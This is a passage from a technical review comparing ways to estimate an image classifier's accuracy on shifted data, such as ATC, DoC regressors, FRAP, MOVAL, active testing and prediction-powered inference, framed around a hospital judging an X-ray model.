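More recent estimators have reduced the error on BREEDS without fitting a line to shifted data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, tested a method called FRAP. It blends the classifier's predictions with those of CLIP, the general image-and-text model, and uses the blend as a substitute for the missing labels. They also tested COTT, which compares the classifier's predictions on the target with the mix of classes in the source. The MAEs on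 new subgroups were:

| Estimator | Living-17 | Nonliving-26 | Entity-13 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoC used directly | 22.43 | 20.27 | 19.79 | 20.89 |
| ATC (entropy version) | 9.26 | 8.85 | 8.39 | 7.33 |
| COTT | 7.75 | 5.83 | 5.76 | 5.93 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 5.37 | 6.66 | 5.90 | 5.54 |

FRAP was more accurate on the new subgroups than on the familiar ones in all four tasks. CLIP, the general model that checks the classifier's answers, was trained on a very broad collection of images, which probably included many of the subgroups withheld from the classifier. This advantage may disappear in a specialised field. On handwritten digits, FRAP's error was 12.42 points, compared with 1.96 for DoC. Li and colleagues acknowledge that FRAP depends on how well the general model performs on the data.

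COTT's low errors also depend on the target, because the method assumes that each class is about as common there as in the source. The balanced design of BREEDS ensures this. The assumption fails on the three worst-subgroup targets above, where every image in a set has the same correct label, and COTT's rank correlations on them were between −0.83 and −0.88.

Li and colleagues did not fit a regressor to labelled shifts, so their study doesn't show how much a fitted line would improve DoC on their networks. Their figures also aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The entropy version of ATC had an error of 8.85 points on Nonliving-26 in their tests and 18.26 points in those by Garg and colleagues. Li and colleagues averaged over networks saved at different stages of training, which may explain part of the difference.

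### Withholding subgroups to make fitting sets

The corrupted sets lack new subgroups, so an obvious remedy is to withhold some labelled subgroups from the classifier's training data and fit the regressor on them. None of these studies tried this, so how much it would help is unknown. Elsahar and Gallé came closest by fitting their regressors on whole domains of text that the classifier hadn't trained on.

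In principle, a vendor with ten labelled subgroups could train ten classifiers, leaving a different subgroup out of each. It would measure each classifier's DoC and drop in accuracy on the subgroup left out, and fit a line to the results. It would then train the final classifier on all ten subgroups and use the line to predict that classifier's drop in accuracy. This requires ten extra training runs and assumes that the final classifier behaves like the ten that were each missing a subgroup. A hospital that buys a finished classifier can't do this itself.

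Even a good line for new subgroups would leave the question of how many of the hospital's patients belong to them. In the earlier example, the intercept was 1 point for familiar subgroups and 14 for new ones. If a share q of the target is new, the two lines combine into

drop in accuracy = 1 + 13q + 1.3 × DoC

With q = 0.5, the familiar line underestimates the drop by 6.5 points and the line for new subgroups overestimates it by 6.5. The hospital would have to estimate q from unlabelled images, but the three standard scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs that Su and colleagues tested flagged new subgroups only weakly. Withheld subgroups could therefore give the vendor a realistic idea of how wrong its estimates might be, but not necessarily of how far to correct the estimate for a particular hospital.

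## How well do estimators do without labelled shifted data?

A hospital without labelled shifted data can still estimate its model's accuracy, but it has to make an assumption in place of the missing labels, because unlabelled target data alone can't determine the accuracy. The estimators below differ mainly in which assumption they make.

### Counting confident predictions

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, counts the target examples on which the classifier is confident enough. Labelled source data determine how much confidence is enough. Let s(x) be a score for input x, either the classifier's confidence or its negative entropy. ATC chooses the threshold t so that

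share of source examples with s(x) < t = error rate on source data

It then applies the same threshold to the target:

estimated target error = share of target examples with s(x) < t

The estimated accuracy is the share at or above t.

Here is an invented example with ten images from each dataset, sorted by confidence:

| Source confidence | Source prediction | Target confidence | Target prediction (unknown to the user) |
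|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 0.96 | right |
| 0.97 | right | 0.91 | wrong |
| 0.95 | right | 0.83 | right |
| 0.92 | right | 0.77 | right |
| 0.88 | wrong | 0.72 | right |
| 0.81 | right | 0.68 | right |
| 0.74 | right | 0.61 | wrong |
| 0.66 | right | 0.55 | wrong |
| 0.58 | wrong | 0.49 | wrong |
| 0.45 | wrong | 0.40 | wrong |

The classifier gets seven source images right, so ATC needs a threshold with seven source scores above it and three below, such as 0.70. Five target images score above 0.70, so ATC estimates the target accuracy at 50%, which is correct. Average confidence would give 69%, and DoC used directly would give 60%.

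ATC reaches the right total even though the threshold misjudges two target images. The image at 0.91 is wrong but above the threshold, and the one at 0.68 is right but below it, so the two mistakes cancel out. In general,

true accuracy − ATC estimate = share right but below t − share wrong but above t

ATC chooses t so that these two shares are equal on source data, and assumes that they are still equal on the target. If the classifier had also been wrong about the image at 0.83, its accuracy would have been 40%, but ATC would still have estimated 50%. This probably explains ATC's large errors on new subpopulations, where classifiers make more confident mistakes.

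Overconfidence alone doesn't make ATC's estimate wrong. If the same rule inflates every score without changing their order, the threshold rises with them and the estimate stays the same. Temperature scaling therefore has no effect on ATC when there are only two classes. With more classes, it can change which of two images scores higher, and so can change the estimate.

Garg and colleagues reported these MAEs in 2022, in percentage points and after temperature scaling:

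| Target | Average confidence | DoC used directly | ATC (confidence) | ATC (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural shift | 6.89 | 6.07 | 3.02 | 2.85 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.91 | 11.08 | 4.25 | 3.87 |
| ImageNet, natural shift | 6.02 | 5.76 | 2.17 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.51 | 7.90 | 2.53 | 4.89 |
| Amazon reviews by new writers | 2.38 | 2.28 | 1.62 | 1.59 |

The Amazon reviews come from WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts. According to the paper's abstract, ATC is two to four times more accurate than earlier methods. That is roughly true for the images, but on the Amazon reviews ATC was less than a point better than average confidence. Temperature scaling didn't always help, and on corrupted ImageNet images it raised the error of ATC's entropy version from 2.61 to 4.89 points.

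Later tests only partly support these results. When Li and colleagues tested ATC in 2026, its error was about 12 points on natural shifts from CIFAR-10 and 14 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, no better than direct DoC. On natural shifts from ImageNet, however, ATC's entropy version had an error of 1.48 points. Li and colleagues used networks saved partway through training, which may explain some of the difference, as on BREEDS. The 2022 errors may therefore not hold for every network.

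### Weighting the source examples

Importance weighting estimates target accuracy from the labelled source examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the target data. If a program sorts the examples into groups, the estimate is the sum of each group's source accuracy multiplied by its share of the target data. A hospital would use the same calculation for familiar subgroups in new proportions. The method assumes that accuracy within each group is the same on source and target data, so the estimate depends heavily on how the groups are chosen.

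With Mandoline, a 2021 method, the user supplies the groups through "slicing functions", which describe how the user expects the data to change. For X-rays, one function could separate images taken on portable machines from other images. Garg and colleagues had no such information, so they grouped examples by the classifier's confidence alone.

Importance weighting with confidence as the only slice did about as well as direct DoC. Its MAE was 5.74 points on natural shifts from CIFAR-10, 6.50 on those from ImageNet and 2.29 on the Amazon reviews. In a simple simulation where the method should in principle be exact, Garg and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on how they binned the confidence scores. These tests provide little evidence about how well Mandoline works with well-chosen slices. Choosing such slices requires some knowledge of the shift but no labelled shifted data.

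### Two models that disagree

Another estimator trains two networks on the same source data with different random settings. It uses the share of target inputs on which they disagree as the estimated error:

estimated target error = share of target inputs with f(x) ≠ f′(x)

The rate at which two networks disagree estimates their error rate if a large collection of such networks is calibrated on the target, which means the share of networks choosing a class equals the probability that the class is correct. Suppose 70% of the networks call an image pneumonia and 30% call it healthy. Two networks picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the collection is calibrated, the image shows pneumonia with probability 0.7, so a random network is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 0.42.

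Assuming calibration on the target removes the need for shifted labels, but the assumption often fails. In tests by Garg and colleagues, disagreement had an error of 4.77 points on natural shifts from CIFAR-10, lower than direct DoC's, but 17.87 points on the Amazon reviews. The researchers fine-tuned the Amazon models from the same pretrained language model, so the two copies probably shared many mistakes. Agreement on the line corrects for some of this by also using the networks' accuracy and agreement on source data.

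### A limit on how bad the accuracy could be

A buyer may care more about the worst plausible accuracy than the best single estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) proposed disagreement discrepancy, a method for estimating this worst case. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) explains and revises the method.

The method trains a second network, the critic, to agree with the classifier on source data and disagree with it as often as possible on the target. The discrepancy is

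discrepancy = disagreement on target − disagreement on source

If the critic always gave the true labels, each disagreement would be an error by the classifier, and the discrepancy would equal the increase in error. The true target labels are unknown, so the method assumes that the trained critic has at least as large a discrepancy as the true labels would. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

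target error ≤ source error + critic's discrepancy + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T))

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target examples. The last term allows for sampling error.

Suppose a classifier has a source error of 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source images and 22% of target images, a discrepancy of 20 points. With 5,000 images from each dataset and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is 3.9 points. The target error is then at most 10 + 20 + 3.9 = 33.9%, so the accuracy is at least about 66%.

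The assumption is plausible because the critic is trained to make the classifier look bad, while the true labels aren't chosen for that purpose. But checking it requires target labels, and training might not find a critic that disagrees enough. The method also assumes that the same labelling rule applies to both datasets.

Mishra and Liu found that where source and target overlap, the critic is trained to agree with the classifier on source images but disagree with it on very similar target images. This makes training unstable and can make the critic disagree more than necessary, so the bound is too pessimistic. Their revision, overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD), first trains a domain classifier to tell source images from target images. It then weights each target image in the disagreement training by the probability that it comes from the target, so images that could have come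 from either dataset get less weight.

ODD adds the assumption that, where source and target overlap, the classifier's target error is no higher than its source error. In the reported experiments, ODD gave tighter bounds than the original method on several real datasets, and they remained reliable. The formula gives no tighter a bound for a fixed critic, so the improvement depends on finding a better critic. ODD should help little if a new scanner makes every target image easy to tell apart from the source images. The domain classifier would then give all the target images weights close to 1, and training would be almost the same as in the original method.

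### What ODP-Bench compares

Published errors are hard to compare because each study uses different networks and targets. *ODP-Bench* (Yu and colleagues, October 2025) avoids this by testing ten methods on the same models and the same 29 shifted datasets. These include corruptions, changes of artistic style, newly collected images, new camera locations and the three worst-subgroup targets. Two datasets contain text and the rest contain images.

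Besides ATC, DoC and agreement on the line, the benchmark includes the nuclear norm, the dispersion score, COTT, and COT, which is a version of COTT without a threshold. It also includes neighbourhood invariance, which checks whether the classifier gives the same class to slightly altered copies of an image. The last two methods, MaNo and MDE, are further summaries of the classifier's outputs.

Yu and colleagues count a method as effective on a dataset if the Spearman correlation between its scores for the models and their true accuracies exceeds 0.7. Agreement on the line passes this threshold on 20 of the 29 datasets, ATC on 19 and COTT on 18. Neighbourhood invariance passes it on 15 of the 27 image datasets. DoC passes it on only five.

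The best method depends on the kind of shift. These are average correlations, calculated from the published results for 23 of the datasets:

| Shift | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement on the line | COTT | DoC | Dispersion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption (4 datasets) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Style (5) | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Data collection (8) | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
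| Camera location (3) | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Worst subgroup (3) | 0.22 | −0.32 | 0.04 | −0.85 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

Neighbourhood invariance has no result for the Amazon reviews, so its data-collection average covers seven datasets.

Corruption is the easiest kind of shift for the leading methods. The best methods also rank models well on many natural targets, so the researchers' conclusion that estimators generally fail on natural shifts is too harsh on them. That conclusion is also partly an effect of averaging over all ten methods, because MDE's scores run in the wrong direction on most datasets and lower every such average. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average correlation is 0.75 with MDE and 0.92 without it.

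The failures on medical images matter more for a hospital. On tissue slides from Camelyon17, the correlation was −0.64 for agreement on the line and 0.30 for ATC, but 0.75 for the dispersion score and 0.80 for COT. On chest X-rays of ill women, the dispersion score did best, with 0.78. It was weak on many other datasets, so a hospital would have had little reason to choose it in advance.

By contrast, nine of the ten methods were effective on NICO++, a set of photographs with varied backgrounds. Yu and colleagues suggest that these backgrounds mostly change the inputs and hardly affect the relation between inputs and labels. If so, the size of a visible change doesn't reliably indicate how hard accuracy is to estimate.

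How well an estimator works also depends on how the model was pretrained. On PACS, ATC, neighbourhood invariance and COTT ranked models better when the models started from CLIP rather than ordinary supervised pretraining, but agreement on the line did best with supervised pretraining.

### A good ranking can hide a large error

ODP-Bench measures how well a method ranks models, so its scores, like those on corrupted images, are a poor measure of the size of the method's errors. A method with small errors can also rank models badly. If three models have true accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, estimates of 79%, 80% and 81% have an MAE of only 7.3 points but put the models in reverse order.

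The Amazon reviews show a similar split in practice. In tests by Garg and colleagues, direct DoC's accuracy estimates on these reviews were off by 2.28 points on average, but its rank correlation in ODP-Bench was −0.23. The two studies used different models. Yu and colleagues also describe their DoC score as only the difference in confidence, without the source accuracy. If they ranked models by that difference alone, they ranked them by expected drop in accuracy rather than expected accuracy, which would put DoC at a disadvantage.

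ODP-Bench doesn't show how these methods compare with fitted regressors either. None of its ten methods is fitted to labelled shifted datasets, so the benchmark has no fitting sets. Agreement on the line fits a line to the agreement between pairs of models, not to labelled shifted datasets. The benchmark reports the nuclear norm and dispersion score as raw scores, without the regression that would turn them into accuracies. It also leaves out methods that require training more models, such as rotation prediction.

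### An outside model as a reference

Most of these methods rely on the classifier's own outputs, which can mislead when the classifier is confidently wrong. FRAP, published by Li and colleagues in June 2026, adds a second opinion from CLIP. It works in four steps:

1. It rescales CLIP's scores so that its predictions on the target are as close as possible to the classifier's.
2. For each image, it averages the two sets of class probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
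3. It scores the image by multiplying the classifier's probability for each class by the blended probability and adding up the results.
4. It sets a threshold on labelled source data, as ATC does, and counts the target images above it.

Suppose the classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for cat. The score is 0.75 if CLIP gives 0.7 and 0.3, but 0.61 if CLIP gives 0.3 and 0.7. Disagreement from CLIP can lower the score of a confident mistake below the threshold. The method assumes that the outside model is accurate enough on the target data to disagree with the classifier on such mistakes.

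Li and colleagues tested FRAP on 18 targets, eight of them from BREEDS. The average MAEs in points were:

| Estimator | MAE |
|---|---|
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.53 |
| COTT | 6.72 |
| FRAP with SigLIP | 7.32 |
| ATC (confidence) | 8.45 |
| ATC (entropy) | 8.48 |
| Average confidence | 12.30 |
| DoC used directly | 12.70 |
| Importance weighting | 13.76 |
| Disagreement between two models | 14.87 |

SigLIP is another general model of images and text. FRAP with CLIP had the lowest average error by a narrow margin and was the best method on six of the 18 targets. Its error was 2.14 points on natural shifts from CIFAR-10 and 11.42 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. On corrupted ImageNet images, COTT's error was 2.14 points and FRAP's was 4.76.

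The researchers also replaced the outside model with random predictions, and the average error was 8.10 points, still slightly lower than ATC's. CLIP's knowledge therefore reduces the error by only about 1.6 points compared with random predictions. Treating CLIP's answers as the true labels gave an error of 10.32 points, so the blending clearly helps. The rescaling in the first step is less clearly useful. With SigLIP, a fixed scale reduced the error from 7.32 to 5.65 points, the lowest average in the study. Li and colleagues leave open how to choose the best outside model, which would matter to a hospital with specialised images.

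### A separate correction for each class

Medical datasets often contain many examples of common conditions and few of rare ones. Classifiers trained on such data tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) address this in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* with MOVAL, a tool they published in October 2026. MOVAL adapts existing methods such as temperature scaling, DoC and ATC by using labelled source data to fit a separate temperature, correction or threshold for each predicted class.

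For an invented example, suppose 90% of a skin classifier's source predictions are "benign" and 10% are "malignant":

| Prediction | Average confidence | Accuracy | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 95% | 90% | −5 points |
| Malignant | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| All | 91.5% | 89% | −2.5 points |

At a new clinic, 40% of the predictions are "malignant". Average confidence is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 60 = 81%, so the single correction gives an estimate of 78.5%. The separate corrections give 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 80 = 86%. The second estimate is right if each type of prediction is as reliable at the clinic as it was on source data. That may not hold if cancer is more common at the clinic than in the source data, because a "malignant" prediction is then more likely to be correct.

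The classification tests used unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with 95 corruptions, and skin lesions. The skin classifier was trained on one collection and tested on seven from other institutions. Separate thresholds reduced ATC's average error across the three tasks from 4.38 to 3.50 points, and from 4.45 to 2.93 when temperature scaling was applied first.

The researchers then combined several estimators into an ensemble. Its error was 3.09 points, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method in that comparison. The two comparisons give different errors for the existing methods, so it is unclear whether the ensemble is better than the best single estimator. They also chose a different combination for each task and measure, which could favour the ensemble if the test results influenced their choice.

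MOVAL can also estimate measures other than accuracy, but less precisely. The ensemble reduced the error in estimating a classifier's sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition that it correctly identifies, from 19.37 to 15.84 points. It did better at estimating how well a program had outlined organs or lesions in MRI scans, scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with an expert's outline. Its error was 3.44 points for slices of the heart and 7.74 for three-dimensional scans of the prostate and brain, about half that of the best existing method. These tests included scans from other machines and institutions, and scans altered by software.

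Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner. They assume labelling standards and patient populations stay the same and that the relation between confidence and correctness carries over. When they tested an unbalanced CIFAR-10 classifier on only its two rarest classes, separate corrections for each class reduced the estimation error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large to be useful.

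### When to prefer a fitted regressor

Of the results here, only those on BREEDS directly compare ATC with a regressor fitted to labelled shifted data, and neither was clearly better. If a developer has only corrupted copies of the source data, these results give little reason to fit a regressor instead of using ATC. DoC fitted to corruptions had an average error of 5.0 points on natural shifts from ImageNet, while ATC's error on such shifts was at most about 2 points in tests from 2022 and 2026. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used different networks and somewhat different targets.

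A fitted regressor is a better choice when the developer has labelled data from several shifts like the one expected. Suppose ATC's estimates were about ten points too high at each of eight earlier hospitals. A regressor could learn to subtract those ten points at the ninth, whereas a threshold set on source data would repeat the mistake. ATC's estimate can be the regressor's input, as it was when Sun and colleagues fitted regressors to the 180 CIFAR-10-Warehouse datasets. The developer can test the regressor by fitting it without one hospital at a time, and keep it only if its estimates for the left-out hospitals are better than ATC's alone.

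## How many labelled target examples would do the same job?

A hospital can also estimate the classifier's accuracy by having a radiologist diagnose a random sample of its X-rays and counting how many the classifier got right. If the accuracy is about 70%, a sample of 54 X-rays gives an expected error of 5 points, the same as DoC had on natural shifts when it was fitted to corruptions.

### The error of a random sample

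Suppose the hospital labels n X-rays and estimates the classifier's accuracy as the share it classified correctly. Each X-ray counts as 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. If p is the true accuracy on all the hospital's X-rays, a single result has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n results has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n).

When errors follow a bell curve, their average size, which the MAE measures, is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard error. This gives

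expected absolute error ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for n gives the number of random labels that would match an estimator with a known MAE:

| MAE to match | Labels at 50% accuracy | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 398 | 334 | 143 |
| 5 points | 64 | 54 | 23 |
| 10 points | 16 | 13 or 14 | 6 |
| 13.65 points | 9 | 7 | 3 |

The last row shows the error that remained on the new subgroups of Living-17 after Garg and colleagues fitted a line to 99 labelled sets. At 70% accuracy, seven labelled photographs from the target would have given an equally good estimate. A bell curve is a rough approximation for such a small sample, but an exact calculation for seven labels also gives an expected error of 13.6 points.

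The first row is more favourable to estimators. ATC had an error of about 2 points on natural shifts from ImageNet. For a model with 70% accuracy, matching that error would take more than 300 labelled examples drawn at random from the target data.

If the hospital is comparing vendors, it can use the same 54 diagnoses to score every classifier, whereas fitted DoC needs a separate regression line for each one.

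### What the calculation assumes

The formula requires a random sample. If the radiologist labels only the X-rays that are quick to read, the estimate will probably be too high, and labelling more of them won't help. Several X-rays from one patient also give less information than the same number from different patients.

The labels must be correct too. Suppose 5% of the diagnoses in a two-class task are wrong, and these mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. A classifier with a true accuracy of 70% then appears to be right on 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 30 = 68% of the X-rays. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) note in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* that, for this reason, test labels need more care than training labels.

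Finally, the target has to stay the same. A sample of patients from January may be a poor guide to accuracy after the hospital replaces its scanner.

The calculation needs no assumption about how the target differs from the source. Han and colleagues show that a labelled target sample is also enough for prediction sets. In both cases, the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many labels.

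### A small average error still leaves a wide interval

An estimate with an expected error of 5 points can miss by more than that. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. At 70% accuracy, that is about 12 points either way with 54 labels and 4.5 points with 400. A hospital that wants a 95% interval of 2 points either way needs about 2,000 labels.

A regressor with an MAE of 5 points would have a similar interval, about 12 points either way, if its errors followed a bell curve centred on zero. But the hospital can calculate the sampling error from its own labels and reduce it by labelling more X-rays, whereas it has to trust that the regressor's published error applies to its patients.

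### When a regressor still saves work

Labelling 54 examples is manageable for one hospital, but a vendor checking 200 hospitals every month would need 54 × 200 × 12 = 129,600 labels a year. A regressor fitted to corrupted source data needs no target labels. Even a single customer may need several estimates, because evaluating one model can require separate test sets for different domains and scenarios, as Fogliato and colleagues point out.

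Labels can also arrive too late. A music-streaming service has to wait to see which subscribers leave, however much it spends on labelling. If listening habits have changed by then, the measured accuracy is out of date. A regressor can estimate accuracy as soon as the model has made its predictions.

In some fields, very few people can supply a label. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of scientific work where one label can take expert researchers weeks in the lab. At one week each, 54 labels would take a single team about a year.

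### Choosing which examples to label

Labels are worth more if the hospital spends them on informative X-rays. Active testing picks examples on which the classifier is likely to be wrong more often, then gives them less weight so that the estimate isn't biased. A second model, called the surrogate, estimates how likely the classifier is to be wrong on each image. To estimate accuracy, the program picks each image with a probability proportional to

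1 − (surrogate's probability for the class that the classifier predicted)

It obtains the image's label, then picks the next one from those that remain. After n labels from a pool of N images, the estimate is

estimated error rate = (1/n) Σₘ vₘ × Lₘ

vₘ = 1 + (N − n)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1)

Here Lₘ is 1 if the classifier was wrong on the m-th image picked and 0 if it was right, and qₘ is the probability with which the program picked that image. If every remaining image is equally likely to be picked, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1), so all the weights are 1 and the estimate is the ordinary average. When the pool is much larger than the sample, an image that is four times as likely to be picked as it would be under uniform selection gets a weight of about a quarter.

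Kossen and colleagues tested this on networks trained on three standard image datasets, using groups of similar networks as surrogates. For the same precision, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing images), and about half as many on CIFAR-100. Most tests estimated the networks' loss, a score that penalises confident mistakes heavily, but the reduction was similar for accuracy on CIFAR-10. Needing a quarter as many labels would reduce 54 to about 14.

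The saving in labels depends on the surrogate. In a test with only 250 training images, Kossen and colleagues used a standard network as its own surrogate, and the estimates were worse than those from random sampling. A network usually gives its confident mistakes a low probability of being wrong, so the program rarely picks them for labelling. When it does pick one, the mistake gets a very large weight and can distort the estimate.

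Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) report in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* that active testing also did worse than random labelling on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They attribute this to a surrogate that predicted the losses poorly. Their method adds predictions from CLIP. It subtracts the part of each measured loss that CLIP's prediction explains, and favours labelling images where the remainder is likely to be large. Its estimates were usually better than those from random labelling or ordinary active testing. The experiments measured loss, so they don't show how many labels the method would save in estimating accuracy.

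In both studies, the image tests used data of the same kind as the training data. A surrogate trained on source data might do worse at a new hospital, because it could make the same confident mistakes as the classifier on unfamiliar patients. The weights would still prevent bias, but the surrogate might no longer reduce the number of labels needed.

Picking one image at a time is also awkward when a hospital sends its X-rays in a single batch to an outside firm for labelling. Fogliato and colleagues therefore choose all the images in advance. They group images by how likely the classifier is to be right, then draw a random sample from each group in proportion to its size. This prevents a sample from containing too many easy images by chance. For one version of CLIP, the approach needed about a tenth as many labels on CIFAR-10 as simple random sampling, but it needed no fewer on a set of frames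 from a simulated environment.

### Correcting the sample with unlabelled examples

A hospital that has already labelled a random sample can still correct for a sample that happens to be easier or harder than its other X-rays. Prediction-powered inference does this with a model's scores on the unlabelled examples. With confidence as the score, the estimate is

estimated accuracy = A_L + λ × (C_all − C_L)

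A_L is the accuracy on the labelled sample, C_L is the average confidence on that sample, and C_all is the average confidence on all the target images. The number λ controls the size of the correction. The original method in effect uses λ = 1, except that it averages confidence over only the unlabelled images. This makes little difference when they far outnumber the labelled ones.

Suppose the classifier is right on 71 of 100 labelled X-rays, and its average confidence is 84% on those X-rays and 82% on all 10,000. The sample seems slightly easier than the full set, so with λ = 1 the estimate is 71 + (82 − 84) = 69%. The classifier is overconfident by 13 points on the sample, but this cancels out in the subtraction, as it does in DoC.

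With the best λ and many more unlabelled than labelled examples, the correction reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between confidence and correctness. The saving can be small even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated, in which case ρ² equals the variance of its confidence divided by p(1 − p), where p is its accuracy. If its accuracy is 70% and its confidence has a standard deviation of 20 points, the saving is 0.04/0.21, or 19%, so 44 labels give as precise an estimate as 54 would without the correction.

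A badly scaled score can make the estimate much worse than the labelled sample alone. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, show this with evaluators, which are programs that score language models' answers. They estimated how often people preferred a model's answers to those of other models. With 100 human judgements, the typical error, calculated from the paper's mean squared errors, was about 4 points for the judgements alone and 70 points for uncorrected prediction-powered inference. The worst evaluators gave scores that didn't match the scale of the outcomes.

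To fix this, they use the labelled sample to fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from the score, then average the line's predictions over all the examples. This gives the formula above with λ equal to the slope of the line. This is also a regression, but each data point is one labelled target example instead of a whole labelled dataset from another shift.

The correction removed the very large errors but saved few labels. With either 100 or 400 labels, the saving was about 3% for human preferences and 10% for a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers. On the second benchmark, 100 labels with the correction were therefore about as useful as 111 without it. These results used scores from separate evaluators to judge language models, so an image classifier's own confidence could save more or fewer labels.

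Very small samples also make the intervals unreliable. In simulations with 20 labels, a version of the method that fits a rising curve instead of a line gave intervals that contained the true value only 81% to 87% of the time.

### Evaluating several classifiers together

A hospital comparing several classifiers can use their combined predictions to infer the missing labels. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, do this with a method called SSME. It starts with a provisional label for each unlabelled example, drawn according to the classifiers' average scores. It then alternates between two steps:

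1. For each class, it estimates how the scores of all the classifiers are distributed together.
2. It uses those distributions to recalculate the probability of each class for every unlabelled example.

The labelled examples keep their true labels throughout. At the end, SSME draws labels for the other examples from the calculated probabilities, scores each classifier against them, and averages the results over many draws.

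The researchers tested SSME on five tasks with two classes, including predicting hospital admission from patient records and detecting toxic comments. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, its accuracy estimates were off by 1.5 points on average, compared with 3.4 for the closest competitor. By the formula for random samples, matching that 1.5-point error with labelled examples alone would take nearly 600 of them if the classifier's accuracy is 70%, and about 255 if it is 90%.

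That saving is much larger than the one from prediction-powered inference, but it shrinks quickly as labels are added. Using labels alone gave 5.6 times SSME's error with 20 labels, 3.0 times with 50 and 1.6 times with 100. For classifiers built on language models, SSME's advantage with 20 labels averaged 2.3 times across several performance measures.

SSME assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution, so a hospital would have to label a random sample of its own X-rays. Mistakes that the classifiers share can also make its estimates wrong, as they can for methods based on agreement between networks. A labelled random sample would show these mistakes at the rate they occur.

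### Which data to label

A hospital with one decision to make is usually better off labelling its own X-rays. It can then directly measure the accuracy it cares about, including any effect of new subpopulations. With 200 labels, the estimate has an expected error of 2.6 percentage points when the true accuracy is 70%.

A vendor may do better to label data from other hospitals and fit a regressor, but only if it expects many customers. Suppose it labels 200 X-rays at each of 20 hospitals, 4,000 in all, and the regressor predicts accuracy at new hospitals with an error of 5 points. The regressor then saves 54 labels per new hospital, so the savings match the original 4,000 labels after about 74 new hospitals. If the error is 10 points, matching them takes about 300 new hospitals.

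A hospital can also combine the regressor's prediction with an estimate from labelled examples. If the regressor's errors average out to zero and are independent of the sampling error, the best weighted average of the two is about as precise as an estimate from a larger random sample. At 70% accuracy, a regressor with a 5-point error adds the equivalent of 54 labels, so a hospital that labels 54 X-rays can reduce its expected error from 5 points to about 3.5. A regressor with a 13.65-point error adds the equivalent of only about seven labels, which barely changes the result.

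*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) studies combined estimates like these for many groups at once. They were generally more precise than estimates from labels alone, but the gain depends on how well the regression predicts performance. The intervals also reach their stated coverage only on average across the groups, so they may be too narrow for a particular hospital.

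The vendor can start labelling before it decides on a regressor. If it labels a random sample at each new hospital and keeps the classifier's outputs, each sample gives a direct estimate of accuracy at that hospital and also serves as a naturally shifted dataset for fitting a regressor later. After enough hospitals, the vendor can fit a regressor to these samples and test whether it would have reduced the number of labels needed at the most recent hospitals.
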